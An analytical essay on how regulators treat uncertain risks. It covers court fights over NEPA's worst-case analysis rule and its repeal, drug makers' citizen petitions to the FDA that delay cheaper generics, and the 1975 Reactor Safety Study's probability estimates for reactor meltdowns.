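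The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues such permits, published an impact statement with a model of an average spill over 24 hours. It concluded from this model that any substantial spill might do severe local damage but would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. Even the trial judge who upheld the statement noted that such a limited model could not support a conclusion about "any spill".

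The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Corps to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo. The Corps replied that such a loss was too unlikely to be worth analysing. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, sided with the Sierra Club. This was the first appeals ruling on the regulation. McChesney (1983) wrote in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* that it was still unclear which projects the regulation covered or how broad an analysis it required.

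All the parties agreed that nobody could model a total cargo loss beyond the first 24 hours. The judges therefore held that the missing information was important and beyond the state of the art, which triggered the regulation. The low probability of such a loss did not excuse the agency from analyzing it, because the regulation already accounted for that by requiring the agency to indicate how probable the worst case was.

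The trial judge had also expected the Sierra Club to show that an accurate analysis was possible. The appeals judges thought this would make the regulation pointless, since it applied only where accurate knowledge was missing. They allowed analysts to project from what they knew about tides and currents without meeting the standard of proof that applied to the rest of the statement. The judges still required some data as a basis and excluded "unreasonable speculation".

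The Fifth Circuit said the regulation existed because agencies had previously "cloaked themselves in ignorance". It also suspected that a consulting firm hired by the applicants had written most or all of the impact statement, and found this particularly troubling because the firm had a stake in the project.

The judges stressed that requiring a worst-case analysis did not bar the permits. They sent the permits back for a different reason, which was that the Corps had counted the benefits of extra bulk cargo without counting the environmental costs. The Corps could reach the same decision once it had corrected the statement. The judges also acknowledged that long environmental lawsuits can end projects by delaying them. A regulation that requires only analysis can therefore still determine whether anyone builds the port.

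### The herbicide cases

The federal Bureau of Land Management sprayed herbicides on forests near Medford, Oregon, every year to kill plants that competed with commercial timber. Its 1978 impact statement covered Silvex, 2,4-D and 12 other herbicides for the next ten years. The statement examined effects on human health only for Silvex and noted that the others had no known adverse effects. The Environmental Protection Agency then suspended the use of Silvex, and the Bureau kept spraying the others.

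A local group sued in 1979. The trial judge relied partly on one of the Bureau's own experts, Dr. Dost, who admitted that scientists were uncertain whether 2,4-D caused cancer. The judge stopped the spraying until the Bureau produced a worst-case analysis. The Bureau appealed, arguing that it need not analyse a harm it considered improbable and that the Environmental Protection Agency had registered the herbicides. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both arguments in *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983). It held that an agency could not leave out the analysis "only because it believes that the worst case is unlikely".

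The court noticed that the uncertainty was different from that in Galveston. Everyone there knew that a supertanker could lose its cargo, and the main uncertainty was how much damage the oil would do. In Oregon, it was not known whether the spray would harm anyone at all. This made the regulation's last requirement awkward, because the Bureau had to indicate the probability of harm when that probability was unknown. An agency could comply honestly by explaining in words what scientists believed and why, but it also had a reason to supply a small number that it could not support.

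The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that the regulation applied only to harms probable enough to be "essential to a reasoned choice", and that the judges had removed this threshold. The Court declined to hear the case.

By then, the Ninth Circuit had gone further in a second herbicide case. The Bureau had written a worst-case analysis but assumed in it that some level of exposure was safe, which the trial judge found inadequate in 1983. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Watt* (1983), some scientific literature indicated that 2,4-D causes cancer, so the Bureau had to assume for the sake of discussion that the herbicides did. The Ninth Circuit upheld this approach in *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), which also covered the Forest Service. The agencies had to begin by assuming that the herbicides caused cancer, and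 could then discuss how likely this was.

### Why conflicting evidence helped the challengers

*The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation* (Rosenbaum, 1984) gives the clearest account of what had changed. When scientists disagree, a court normally lets an agency choose among the competing opinions, as long as its choice is reasonable. A court might well have accepted the Bureau's assumption of a safe dose on that basis. But a worst-case analysis has to describe the worst case, so the agency had to adopt the worst assumption that was still reasonable. The evidence on herbicides conflicted so much that it would have been reasonable to assume that no exposure was safe, so the Bureau had to assume this.

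Suppose nine competent studies point to a safe dose and a tenth, equally competent, finds tumours at every dose tested. The agency can rely on the nine under ordinary review, but under the worst-case rule the tenth determines the assumption. If the agency pays for five more studies and all are reassuring, the tenth still determines the assumption unless the new work is strong enough to make its conclusion unreasonable. A new competent study that found greater harm, however, could make the assumption worse.

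A challenger therefore needed only one respectable scientist who disagreed, while the agency had to discredit every such scientist. The tobacco companies had worked for decades to prolong a controversy. Under this regulation, a chemical's critics would have benefited just as much from a controversy and could have won without persuading most scientists.

The judges tried to limit this. They repeatedly referred to reasonable speculation, which excluded pure invention, and Rosenbaum points out that reading "worst" literally would have forced agencies to consider an endless series of "what ifs". The Ninth Circuit also wanted agencies to describe a range of bad outcomes, not just one catastrophe. But these limits excluded only unreasonable fears, so the analysis still had to start from a reasonable fear even if most experts rejected it.

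### What happened to the spraying

The rulings stopped a great deal of herbicide spraying. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the appeals court upheld and broadened two injunctions against herbicides in Oregon forests. The trial judge, James Burns, later recalled that on 1 March 1984 he banned all herbicide spraying in the Forest Service's Region Six, which covers Oregon and Washington, and in the Bureau's Oregon districts. The ban was to last until a worst-case analysis was complete.

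The following year another judge stopped the use of four synthetic insecticides in Oregon immediately, and in the rest of the country from January 1986. The plaintiffs had attacked the impact statement on many grounds, including that the agency had "tacked on" its worst-case analysis at the last minute (Environmental Law Reporter, 1985). The judge left the agency free to use *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterial insecticide.

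Rosenbaum (1985), in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule*, partly defended the regulation and called the litigation "a stunningly effective tool" for thwarting the agencies' plans. He acknowledged that people who sue over an impact statement may care little about the statement. They hope that delay and a second look will make the agency give up a bad project, and don't expect the court to order a better one.

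The agencies gradually learned to write worst-case analyses that courts would accept. In April 1988, four years after Burns's ban, the appeals court accepted the Bureau's analysis for controlling weeds in five northwestern states, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988). The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on the Forest Service's plans for Northern California. The Forest Service "assumed" that seven of the 13 approved herbicides could cause cancer in people, as the Ninth Circuit had required in Oregon. Most residents and visitors would receive less than one ten-thousandth of the dose that had caused ill effects in laboratory studies. In the worst case, a helicopter would accidentally spray someone who then drank tainted water, ate tainted food and walked into sprayed land.

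In 1994, a court upheld the impact statement for herbicides in the national forests of the Pacific Southwest (*Salmon River Concerned Citizens v. Robertson*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1994). So the assumption that the chemicals caused cancer did not by itself end spraying. It delayed the agencies for years, and they then went ahead with documents in which they took the danger more seriously. It is much harder to say whether anyone's health improved as a result.

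### The repeal

The Council began trying to relax the requirement in August 1983, before either of the Ninth Circuit's herbicide rulings. It proposed guidance that would let agencies skip the analysis for effects with an extremely low probability. Critics objected that this would exclude the rare disasters that most needed attention, and the Council withdrew the proposal six months later. Meanwhile, agencies that had lost in court lobbied to change the regulation itself.

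In December 1984 the Council asked for views, and in August 1985 it published a proposed replacement. It counted the replies to both:

| Who replied | Request for views | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Business and industry | 68 | 81 |
| Public interest groups | 33 | 30 |
| Private individuals | 19 | 39 |
| Federal agencies | 23 | 15 |
| State governments | 16 | 14 |
| Local governments | None listed | 4 |
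| Members of Congress or other legislative interests | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **161** | **184** |

A majority of respondents criticised the worst-case requirement in the first round and favoured an amendment in the second. But 96 of the 184 replies in the second round came from business and federal agencies. These included people who wanted to build projects and officials whose environmental impact statements had repeatedly lost in court. The Council did not break down opinions by group, so its count reflects who chose to reply more than whether the regulation worked.

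The Council objected that anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. It also said the method had no connection with the research on risk and uncertainty, and the Federal Register quotes the risk researcher Paul Slovic as saying that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". Another complaint was that litigation was forcing agencies to spend time on documents that decision-makers did not find useful. In the final notice, in April 1986, the Council called the requirement unproductive and ineffective, and said it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

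Slovic's criticism is the most persuasive of these, because the regulation never defined where the reasonable worst case ends. The Council's main example is weaker. It presented *Save Our Ecosystems* as a case in which judges made the Bureau assume a cancer risk even though the Bureau contended that no credible data supported one. It left out that the judges had called this contention "specious in light of the evidence presented by plaintiffs' experts", in a passage that Rosenbaum quotes. The plaintiffs may have been wrong about cancer, but the dispute was over conflicting evidence, and the Council described it as if the plaintiffs had presented no evidence.

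The replacement took effect on 27 May 1986. Agencies still had to disclose that information was missing, and to obtain it if it was essential and the cost was not exorbitant. If they could not obtain it, they now had to explain why it mattered, summarise the "existing credible scientific evidence", and evaluate the possible harms using theories or methods that scientists generally accepted. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, avoided "pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason". Courts used that term for a common-sense limit on what an impact statement must cover.

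Under the new text, an agency had to report responsible opposing views if they were scientifically credible, but it could then use its own judgement to decide which view to accept. In the earlier example, it would have to describe the tenth study but could again rely on the other nine. Courts also tend to defer to agencies on whether scientific evidence is credible, so a challenger would find it harder to win with one dissenting expert.

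The Council also dropped the duty to state how probable the harm was. Some commenters wanted to keep it, but the Council only encouraged agencies to include probabilities when the data were "relatively reliable". This was a sensible precaution against false precision, since agencies were no longer under pressure to put a figure on a probability they could not estimate.

### What the defenders said

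The regulation's defenders had good reason to criticise the agencies' behaviour. One commenter, unnamed in the Federal Register, described the high cost standard as a deliberate answer to agencies' "demonstrated reluctance to seek out information". Another asked whether worst-case analysis was impossible or whether agencies were resisting it because they did not want to admit the harms of their favourite programmes. The Bureau's 1978 statement, which covered the health effects of one herbicide out of 14, suggests that this suspicion was at least reasonable.

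Rosenbaum describes another Oregon case, in which the Forest Service assumed it could prevent logging from causing landslides, although its earlier attempts had failed. The slides destroyed places where fish spawned. A judge ordered the agency to disclose the uncertainty and analyse the worst case. Logging above a trout stream is an ordinary activity, and the doubt about preventing landslides came from the agency's own record.

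The defenders won some concessions on research. The Council had first proposed to replace the "exorbitant" costs standard with a vaguer test of reasonable effort, but it restored the original after objections. The 1985 proposal had also required credible support for a possible harm before the agency's duties applied, whereas in the final version missing information triggered those duties and credibility was only a standard for the evidence the agency used in its evaluation. An agency could no longer dismiss a gap by saying that nobody had found credible evidence of harm.

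It was harder to decide how much research an agency should do. In *Save Our Ecosystems*, the Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service could be required to do original research on the herbicides it sprayed. Masterman, a lawyer who had worked at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), objected that Congress had made the EPA responsible for assessing herbicides. She has a point about expertise. But if the agency that sprays can rely on another agency's registration, and the registering agency has no conclusive data on a safe dose, nobody has a strong reason to find out what dose is safe.

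Rosenbaum mainly argued that a sensible person sometimes plans for harms that science has not yet investigated. He compared this to packing an umbrella for a trip to Chicago without a forecast. The example is weak because everyone knows that it rains in Chicago, and he conceded in a footnote that such common knowledge might count as credible evidence. His better example was a new power line that would expose many people to a form of radiation that nobody has studied, though other forms are known to harm health. A proper study would take years and cost millions, but monitoring people's health could be worthwhile even without credible evidence that this radiation is dangerous. He feared that the credible-evidence test would let an agency ignore the possibility, and he asked when a lack of evidence should count as evidence that there is no harm.

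He also doubted that repeal was necessary. Judges had already settled many of the regulation's main questions, and he expected compliance to become routine. A new text would restart the arguments, beginning with the meaning of "credible scientific evidence", which the Council chose not to define narrowly. The agency won the 1988 weed-control case under the old version, which fits his prediction that agencies would learn to comply.

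Masterman, however, thought that requiring worst-case analyses could harm environmentalists. Officials could justifiably ignore pages of guesswork, and agencies would have less money to develop better methods of studying risk. This was a prediction, and she gave no examples of it happening.

### Methow Valley and after

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after the repeal. In 1987 it ordered one for a ski resort in Washington State that might harm a herd of mule deer, and in another case it told the Army Corps of Engineers to do one for a dam in Oregon or carry out more research. It reasoned that the 1978 regulation had only written down what the courts already required, so the Council could not repeal the duty by changing the text. Masterman replied that the courts in the earlier cases had required reasonable forecasting and never mentioned worst cases, and that the Fifth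 Circuit had called the method an innovation.

On 1 May 1989, the Supreme Court agreed with her conclusion. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, the ski resort case, it held that the Act does not require a worst-case analysis and that the Council had good reason to change its regulation. It also held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency that has properly examined the danger to the deer may still decide that the resort is worth it. Five weeks before the ruling, the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska, the kind of accident the Sierra Club had worried about at Galveston.

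The 1986 text lasted 34 years. In 2020 the Council renumbered it and allowed agencies to leave out essential information if the cost of getting it was "unreasonable". Previously the cost had to be exorbitant. In 2023 Congress added a similar limit to the Act for agencies deciding how detailed a review a project needs. In February 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the Council issued a rule removing all of its regulations under the Act, including this one. The removal took effect that April, and the Council made it final in January 2026. Agencies still have to write impact statements, but they now follow their own procedures.

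The Supreme Court has also made it harder to use a flawed statement to stop a project. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, it told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what a statement covers. It also said a court need not cancel an approval over a defect unless there is reason to believe the agency might have decided differently had the defect been fixed. The Bureau of Land Management wanted to spray in 1984 and probably still would have after adding the missing pages, so its opponents would find it much harder to win the same injunctions today.

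## Drug companies' safety petitions against cheaper rivals

Unlike the people who stopped the herbicide spraying, those who raise safety doubts in the American drug market often have a competing product to sell. A drug company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to approve a competitor's cheaper version of a medicine until a question about its safety is settled, and each month the FDA spends on the question can be worth millions of dollars to the company that raised it. The FDA has to rule on every such request and has reported the results to Congress since 2008, so we can count how often the doubts persuaded the agency.

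### Generic approval and the citizen petition

Before selling a new drug, a company has to convince the FDA that it is safe and works, usually through large clinical trials. The company then sells the drug without competition until its patents run out or a court overturns them. The law also grants periods of "exclusivity", when the FDA may not approve a competing version regardless of patents. After that, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets other companies sell copies, called generics, without repeating the trials. A generic maker has to show that its copy is *bioequivalent*, meaning that the body absorbs the active ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent as with the original.

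In the usual test, volunteers take both versions at different times while researchers measure the drug in their blood. The FDA normally wants the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's blood levels to the original's to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. A copy that delivers 95% as much of the drug on average passes if its interval runs from 90% to 100% but fails if it runs from 78% to 116%, although the best estimate is the same. The generic maker therefore has to bound the difference in dose, rather than the probability of harm, before it can sell the drug.

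In *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017) report that generics fill more than 80% of American prescriptions and that most eventually cost 80–85% less than the original drug. The original drug's maker loses most of its income from that drug when generics arrive.

A *citizen petition* is a formal request that the FDA take or refrain from some action. The FDA set up the procedure in the 1970s so that ordinary people could take part in its decisions, when reformers hoped public participation would keep agencies from serving the industries they regulated. But anyone can file a petition, including a drug company. It might argue that a generic's bioequivalence test measured the wrong thing, or that the label needs another warning. In *Citizen Petitions Are Crucial In Managing A Drug's Life Cycle*, Ravitz, Ravitz and colleagues list requests a company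 might make, including extra bioequivalence measurements, impurity tests and longer exclusivity for its own drug. The list shows that lawyers were recommending petitions as a business tool, but a company could use them that way and still believe what it wrote.

### Felodipine and Seville orange juice

Mutual Pharmaceuticals had sold a generic version of felodipine, a blood pressure medicine, since the FDA approved it in 2004. Another generic maker, Mylan, applied in early 2007 to sell its own. On 29 November 2007 Mutual petitioned the FDA to approve no more generic versions while the agency considered a new warning about orange juice.

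Mutual cited a study in which juice from Seville oranges, the bitter kind used in marmalade, had a different effect from ordinary orange juice on how the body handled felodipine. It wanted the FDA to ask the original manufacturer which juice it had used in its tests. Mutual would have kept selling its own pills under the existing label in the meantime.

The FDA searched its database of side effects and found no reported interaction between Seville oranges and any drug. It told Mutual that the study did not present a serious safety concern, but agreed to qualify the statement on the original drug's label that orange juice had no apparent effect. The FDA also noticed that Mutual had certified that it first learned of the study on 5 November 2007, although the study came out in 2001, before Mutual's own generic was on the market.

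The FDA denied the petition on 17 April 2008, 140 days after Mutual filed it, and approved Mylan's drug the same day. Feldman and colleagues put the original drug's 2007 sales at $251 million, or about $96 million over 140 days. If competition from Mylan had reduced that by even a tenth, the delay would have cost patients and insurers nearly $10 million.

Feldman and colleagues conclude that a baseless petition cost consumers "untold millions". The petition does look weak, but the delay is harder to prove. Mylan's application took little more than a year from start to finish, whereas the applications in their study took about four years on average, so the FDA might not have been ready to approve it any sooner. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, points out in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018) that when the FDA rejects a petition and approves the generic on the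 same day, it may have finished with the petition earlier and held back its answer until the generic was ready, because a company whose petition fails before the approval can go straight to court.

The sums were much larger for best-selling drugs. Biovail petitioned against generic versions of its antidepressant Wellbutrin XL. Carrier and Daryl Wander estimated that the petition delayed them by 133 days and cost consumers $600 million, or about $4.5 million a day. They estimated that a delay of more than three years to generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien cost $3.1 billion. With sums this large, a company could profit from a petition that had almost no chance of success. According to California Healthline's *Use of Citizen Petitions Questioned*, Biovail maintained that its Wellbutrin petition reflected worries about the safety and bioequivalence of a version that Impax wanted to sell,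 while Impax called the petition "a sham".

### How often the FDA said no

*New Study Examines Citizen Petitions* (Karst, 2012) describes the first large count, in which Carrier and Wander analysed petitions submitted between 2001 and 2010. The FDA denied 81% of the petitions that competitors filed against drug companies.

Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined every petition from 2011 to 2015 that asked the FDA to act against a pending generic under section 505(q) of the drug law. Brand-name drug companies filed 92% of these petitions, and the FDA denied 92% of them. About 39% of the petitions arrived within six months of the end of a patent or exclusivity period, which is when a generic could enter the market, and the FDA denied 98% of those.

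The FDA's own figures show a lower denial rate. Of the 105 petitions it closed in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, it denied 69% outright and partly granted another 25%. The other 7 were granted or withdrawn. The two counts cover slightly different periods, but they nearly match if partial grants count as denials. That may be fair, because the FDA often "grants" something it was going to do anyway. For example, one company asked it to hold back generic versions of argatroban, which prevents blood clots. The FDA granted the request "to the extent it is consistent with our current policies", which added nothing to what the generic maker had to prove.

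Feldman and colleagues studied when petitions were filed rather than whether they succeeded. They gathered 1,790 petitions from 2000 to 2012 on every subject the FDA handles, including food and tobacco, and kept the 249 drug petitions that could have delayed a generic, without judging the merits of their arguments. The yearly number of these petitions rose from 2 in 2000 to 28 in 2012. For 158 of them, the researchers could find the approval date of the generic most likely to be affected, and 33 of those (21%) were filed in the last six months before approval. If companies had filed at random times during a four-year review, only about 12% would have been filed that late.

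This comparison exaggerates the pattern somewhat, since some reviews were much shorter than four years. When Feldman and colleagues measured each petition's position within its own review, 37% fell in the last 30% of the time, which they acknowledge is not significantly different from an even spread. After Congress changed the law in 2007, the share was higher, at 43%. But the new law also made the FDA answer petitions sooner. If the agency used to hold an approval until it had answered the petition, a faster answer would bring the approval closer to the petition even if companies had not changed when they filed.

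### What a denial leaves open

A denial shows that the FDA disagreed with a petition or thought the evidence too weak, but it doesn't show what the company believed. There are no internal company records here comparable to the tobacco files, and a manufacturer that has watched patients take its drug for fifteen years might honestly worry about a copy tested on a few dozen volunteers.

Some of the striking percentages also result partly from how the researchers chose the cases. Carrier and Minniti found that the FDA granted none of the petitions it decided on the same day it approved the generic. This is to be expected, since granting a request to keep a drug off the market would usually mean not approving it that day.

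Some petitioners were right, and the FDA agreed with the company selling the original drug even though that company stood to profit from the ruling. A generic's label normally has to match the original's, but the FDA may let the generic maker leave out a use that is still under patent or exclusivity, provided the drug remains safe without that information. In September 2004, ruling on a petition filed in 2003, the FDA refused to permit such an omission from the label of generic sirolimus, which stops the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. FDA Law Blog's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions! Our Updated Labeling Carve-Out Citizen Petition Scorecard* lists one other refusal, in 2011, for the gout drug colchicine.

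The Wellbutrin case is less clear than the $600 million cost suggests. The FDA approved Impax's version, but patients complained about the 300 mg tablet, and in October 2012 the agency announced that the tablet was not equivalent to the original. Impax withdrew it. This does not prove that Biovail's 2006 arguments were correct or made in good faith. But anyone who attributes the $600 million to a frivolous petition should also count the years that patients spent taking a copy the FDA should not have approved.

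A high denial rate is therefore good evidence that most petitions did not help the FDA, but fairly weak evidence about any single petition. Frequent denials, late filing and very large profits together make it likely that companies often filed to delay cheaper rivals, though we can't determine how often from this evidence.

### The 2007 reform

The FDA told Congress that many petitions "might reasonably appear to have been filed in an attempt to delay approval" of generics, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Re-Examining Citizen Petition Process To Speed Generic Approvals* (2005). PhRMA, the trade association for the big drug companies, replied that there was only "scant" evidence of petitions filed purely to block generics, according to MM+M's *PhRMA petitions don't delay approval*. It warned that companies might go to court instead if Congress changed the procedure. Congress changed it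 in September 2007 by adding section 505(q), which covers petitions about a competitor's pending application.

Its most important clause forbids the FDA to delay an approval because of a petition unless the agency finds that the delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA then has 30 days to tell the generic maker about the delay and explain the reason. The generic maker still has to prove bioequivalence, so the drug remains blocked by default, but a competitor's doubts can't hold it up further unless the FDA considers them serious enough.

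Congress also required petitioners to certify that they have included the unfavourable information they know of, give the date they learned of the problem, and name anyone paying for the petition. Mutual filed its orange juice petition two months after the law passed. The certified date allowed the FDA to point out that the study was six years old, but the agency did so only in a footnote. Companies can also learn of a problem and wait to file. Mylan, which had itself been the target of a petition in 2008, petitioned in January 2015 against a generic version of its own EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions. Carrier calculates that Mylan had probably known about the rival product for more than four years. He proposes requiring petitioners to file within a year of discovering a problem.

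A third clause gave the FDA 180 days to answer, which Congress cut to 150 in 2012. The agency cannot extend the deadline, even if the petitioner agrees. Before the reform, a petition could stay open for years. ViroPharma, which sold the antibiotic Vancocin, petitioned in March 2006, and the FDA did not answer until April 2012. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused the company of making 24 meritless petition filings about the drug. Courts dismissed the case because the FTC had relied on a law covering only current or imminent violations, so they never decided whether the filings were a sham. The deadline does little against repeated filings, since a company can file another petition and start a new 150 days.

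The last clause let the FDA reject a petition without a full answer, but only if the petitioner's primary purpose was delay and the petition raised no valid scientific or regulatory issue "on its face". The FDA called this standard "extremely difficult to meet" and had never used the power by the end of fiscal year 2014. A petition is a technical document about safety, written by people who know the drug well, so it will nearly always contain something that looks like a valid issue. An official who dismisses it after a quick reading may have to explain that decision if patients are later harmed. The companies risked little, because the law set no fine for a baseless petition. A 2006 bill had proposed fines of up to $1 million, according to The Tan Sheet's *Bill to stop citizen petition "abuse"*.

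In September 2019 the FDA issued new guidance on how it would judge a petitioner's purpose. If it concluded that a company had filed mainly to cause delay, it could say so in its answer, and it intended to refer the company to the FTC and report the matter to Congress. FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* describes the only such finding in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The petition arrived on 8 November 2021. On 15 December, after 37 of the permitted 150 days, the FDA replied that the petition appeared to be intended to cause delay and raised no valid issue.

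### How many approvals the petitions delayed

Congress made the FDA report each year on how many petitions it received under section 505(q) and how many approvals they delayed. The latest edition listed by the agency, FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, runs to September 2023. It gives the outcome of every petition resolved since the reform, grouped here into three periods:

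| Fiscal years | Resolved | Denied | Partly granted | Granted | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 97 | 62 | 26 | 7 | 2 |
| 2013–2018 | 134 | 98 | 28 | 3 | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 34 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **265** | **189** | **58** | **10** | **8** |

The FDA reported that petitions delayed only ten approvals between 2008 and 2015. It initially reported one 28-day delay for 2017, but FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* corrects this to zero because the delay happened in fiscal year 2016 and was already in that year's report. From fiscal year 2021 to 2023, the agency approved 2,363 applications of the kinds covered by the law and reported that petitions had delayed none of them.

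These figures seem to conflict with losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the Wellbutrin and Ambien petitions came before the reform. Most of the remaining discrepancy comes from how the FDA defines delay. The FDA counts no delay if it answers the petition within the deadline. It also counts none if the generic was not ready for approval when the deadline arrived, even if reviewers would have finished sooner without the petition. Under this definition, a petition that held up a drug for 133 days, as Biovail's reportedly did, would not appear in the reports.

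Carrier objects that the FDA's own guidance uses a better test, which is whether the generic would have been ready "but for" the issues in the petition. The annual reports also leave out petitions that a company files before any generic maker has applied, and those about the six months of exclusivity that the first generic can earn, so the agency's count is best read as a minimum. The critics' estimates are uncertain too, because they depend on when the FDA would otherwise have approved the drug, which outsiders rarely know. Feldman and colleagues found that reviews with a linked petition averaged 15.8 quarters before the reform and 17.0 after it, but they had no comparison group of generics without petitions, so a general backlog at the FDA could explain the difference.

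The number of petitions has fallen, but the 2007 law probably did not cause this by itself. The FDA received 21 petitions under section 505(q) in fiscal year 2008 and 28 in 2014, and the drop came years later. The agency resolved 28 petitions in fiscal year 2017, 21 in 2018 and 8 in 2019, and it received only 5 in 2021, 7 in 2022 and 4 in 2023.

The timing of the decline fits the guidance better than the law. The FDA published a draft in October 2018, the first month of fiscal year 2019, so companies had nearly a year's notice of the final version. The FTC had also sued ViroPharma in 2017, which may have made other companies more careful. FDA's *Fourteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* rightly says only that the guidance "may have contributed" to the decline. The guidance also set out which petitions count under section 505(q), so part of the decline could reflect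 a change in classification. Still, if the threat of a public finding and a referral did discourage companies, it achieved more than the power of summary denial, which the agency could hardly ever use.

To meet the 150-day deadline, the FDA has to put competitors' petitions ahead of other matters, including petitions from people with no commercial interest. In 2014, for instance, the consumer group Public Citizen asked for a warning about heart attacks on testosterone drugs. Section 505(q) gives priority to a rival's complaint about a pending generic, but not to a request like that. The FDA has repeatedly told Congress that it met the deadlines partly by taking staff away from other work. Nobody outside the agency knows how much time this took, because the FDA has not had to publish the hours or money spent, though Carrier thinks it should. With only four petitions in fiscal year 2023, the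 burden must be far smaller than it was in 2014, but the FDA was still complaining about it.

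## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and its error bars

The FDA can have a generic pill tested on volunteers before approving it, but nobody can test a nuclear meltdown that way. By 1975, American commercial reactors of the main types had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without melting any fuel. By the formula for clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a meltdown was still about 1 in 67 per reactor per year, so a much smaller number had to come from calculation rather than from the operating record.

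### Why regulators wanted a probability

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an upper estimate of the harm a large reactor accident could do. It gave no probability for such an accident because experts did not think they could estimate one. That year Congress also passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies have to pay after an accident.

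Hendrie (1979) recounts the study's origins in a statement to Congress as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulatory work in 1975. In August 1972 the older agency told Congress that it had begun a study to help it recommend whether to extend or change the Act. The agency therefore had a use for a low risk estimate before anyone had calculated one.

The agency recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), Rasmussen had to assess a machine with thousands of safety components. He proposed to calculate the probability of each chain of failures that could melt the core, then add those probabilities together. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

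### How the team built the number

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system, such as the emergency cooling, and traces back through every combination of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The team had failure rates for many of these parts, often from other industries, and used expert judgement where it had none. From these it could estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if no such system ever had.

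Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and that either of two emergency pumps can save the core. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of a melt by this path is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year

If one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as a fire in a shared cable duct, both pumps fail together about once in 1,000 attempts from shared causes alone. Separate failures add about 0.00008 (0.009 × 0.009). The chance of a melt by this path rises to about 1 in 930,000 per year, eleven times the first answer. A third pump with its cable in the same duct would hardly reduce that chance, although simple multiplication would lower the estimate by another factor of 100.

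Engineers call these common cause failures. The team tried to allow for them, but one of its methods was very weak. To find the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to shut down a reactor, it calculated two extremes. If the rods failed independently, the chance was one in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred involved all three rods, the chance was one in a million. The team multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Nobody had evidence for preferring either method, or for thinking that the true chance lay halfway between the extremes on any scale.

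### The comparison with meteorites

Adding up all the paths, the team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. For the 100 reactors that it expected to be running by about 1980, the study's executive summary set the rare, deadly accidents beside more familiar disasters:

| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
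|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Explosion | Once in 16 years | Once in 120 years |
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

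The summary also put one person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. The notes to its graphs gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of 5 in either direction. Applying that factor to the chance of a core melt would give a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

The nuclear row counts only people who die soon after the accident. A footnote in the summary explained this, but the graphs were labeled just "fatalities". The summary also described a severe accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year. It would cause about 170 extra cancers a year among some 10 million people, mostly over a few decades, so the total could reach thousands. With 100 reactors, such an accident would happen about once in 10,000 years. A reader who counted potentially fatal cancers as well as deaths soon after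 the accident would therefore expect a disaster on this scale about a hundred times as often as the last row of the table suggests.

### The critics and the Lewis review

*The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, disputed the government's claim that the study had shown reactors to be safe. It also criticized the study's treatment of quality assurance, meaning the checks that builders and operators follow the design. A fault tree describes the plant as designed, so if workers have run two supposedly separate cables through the same tray, the tree still shows the systems they serve as independent.

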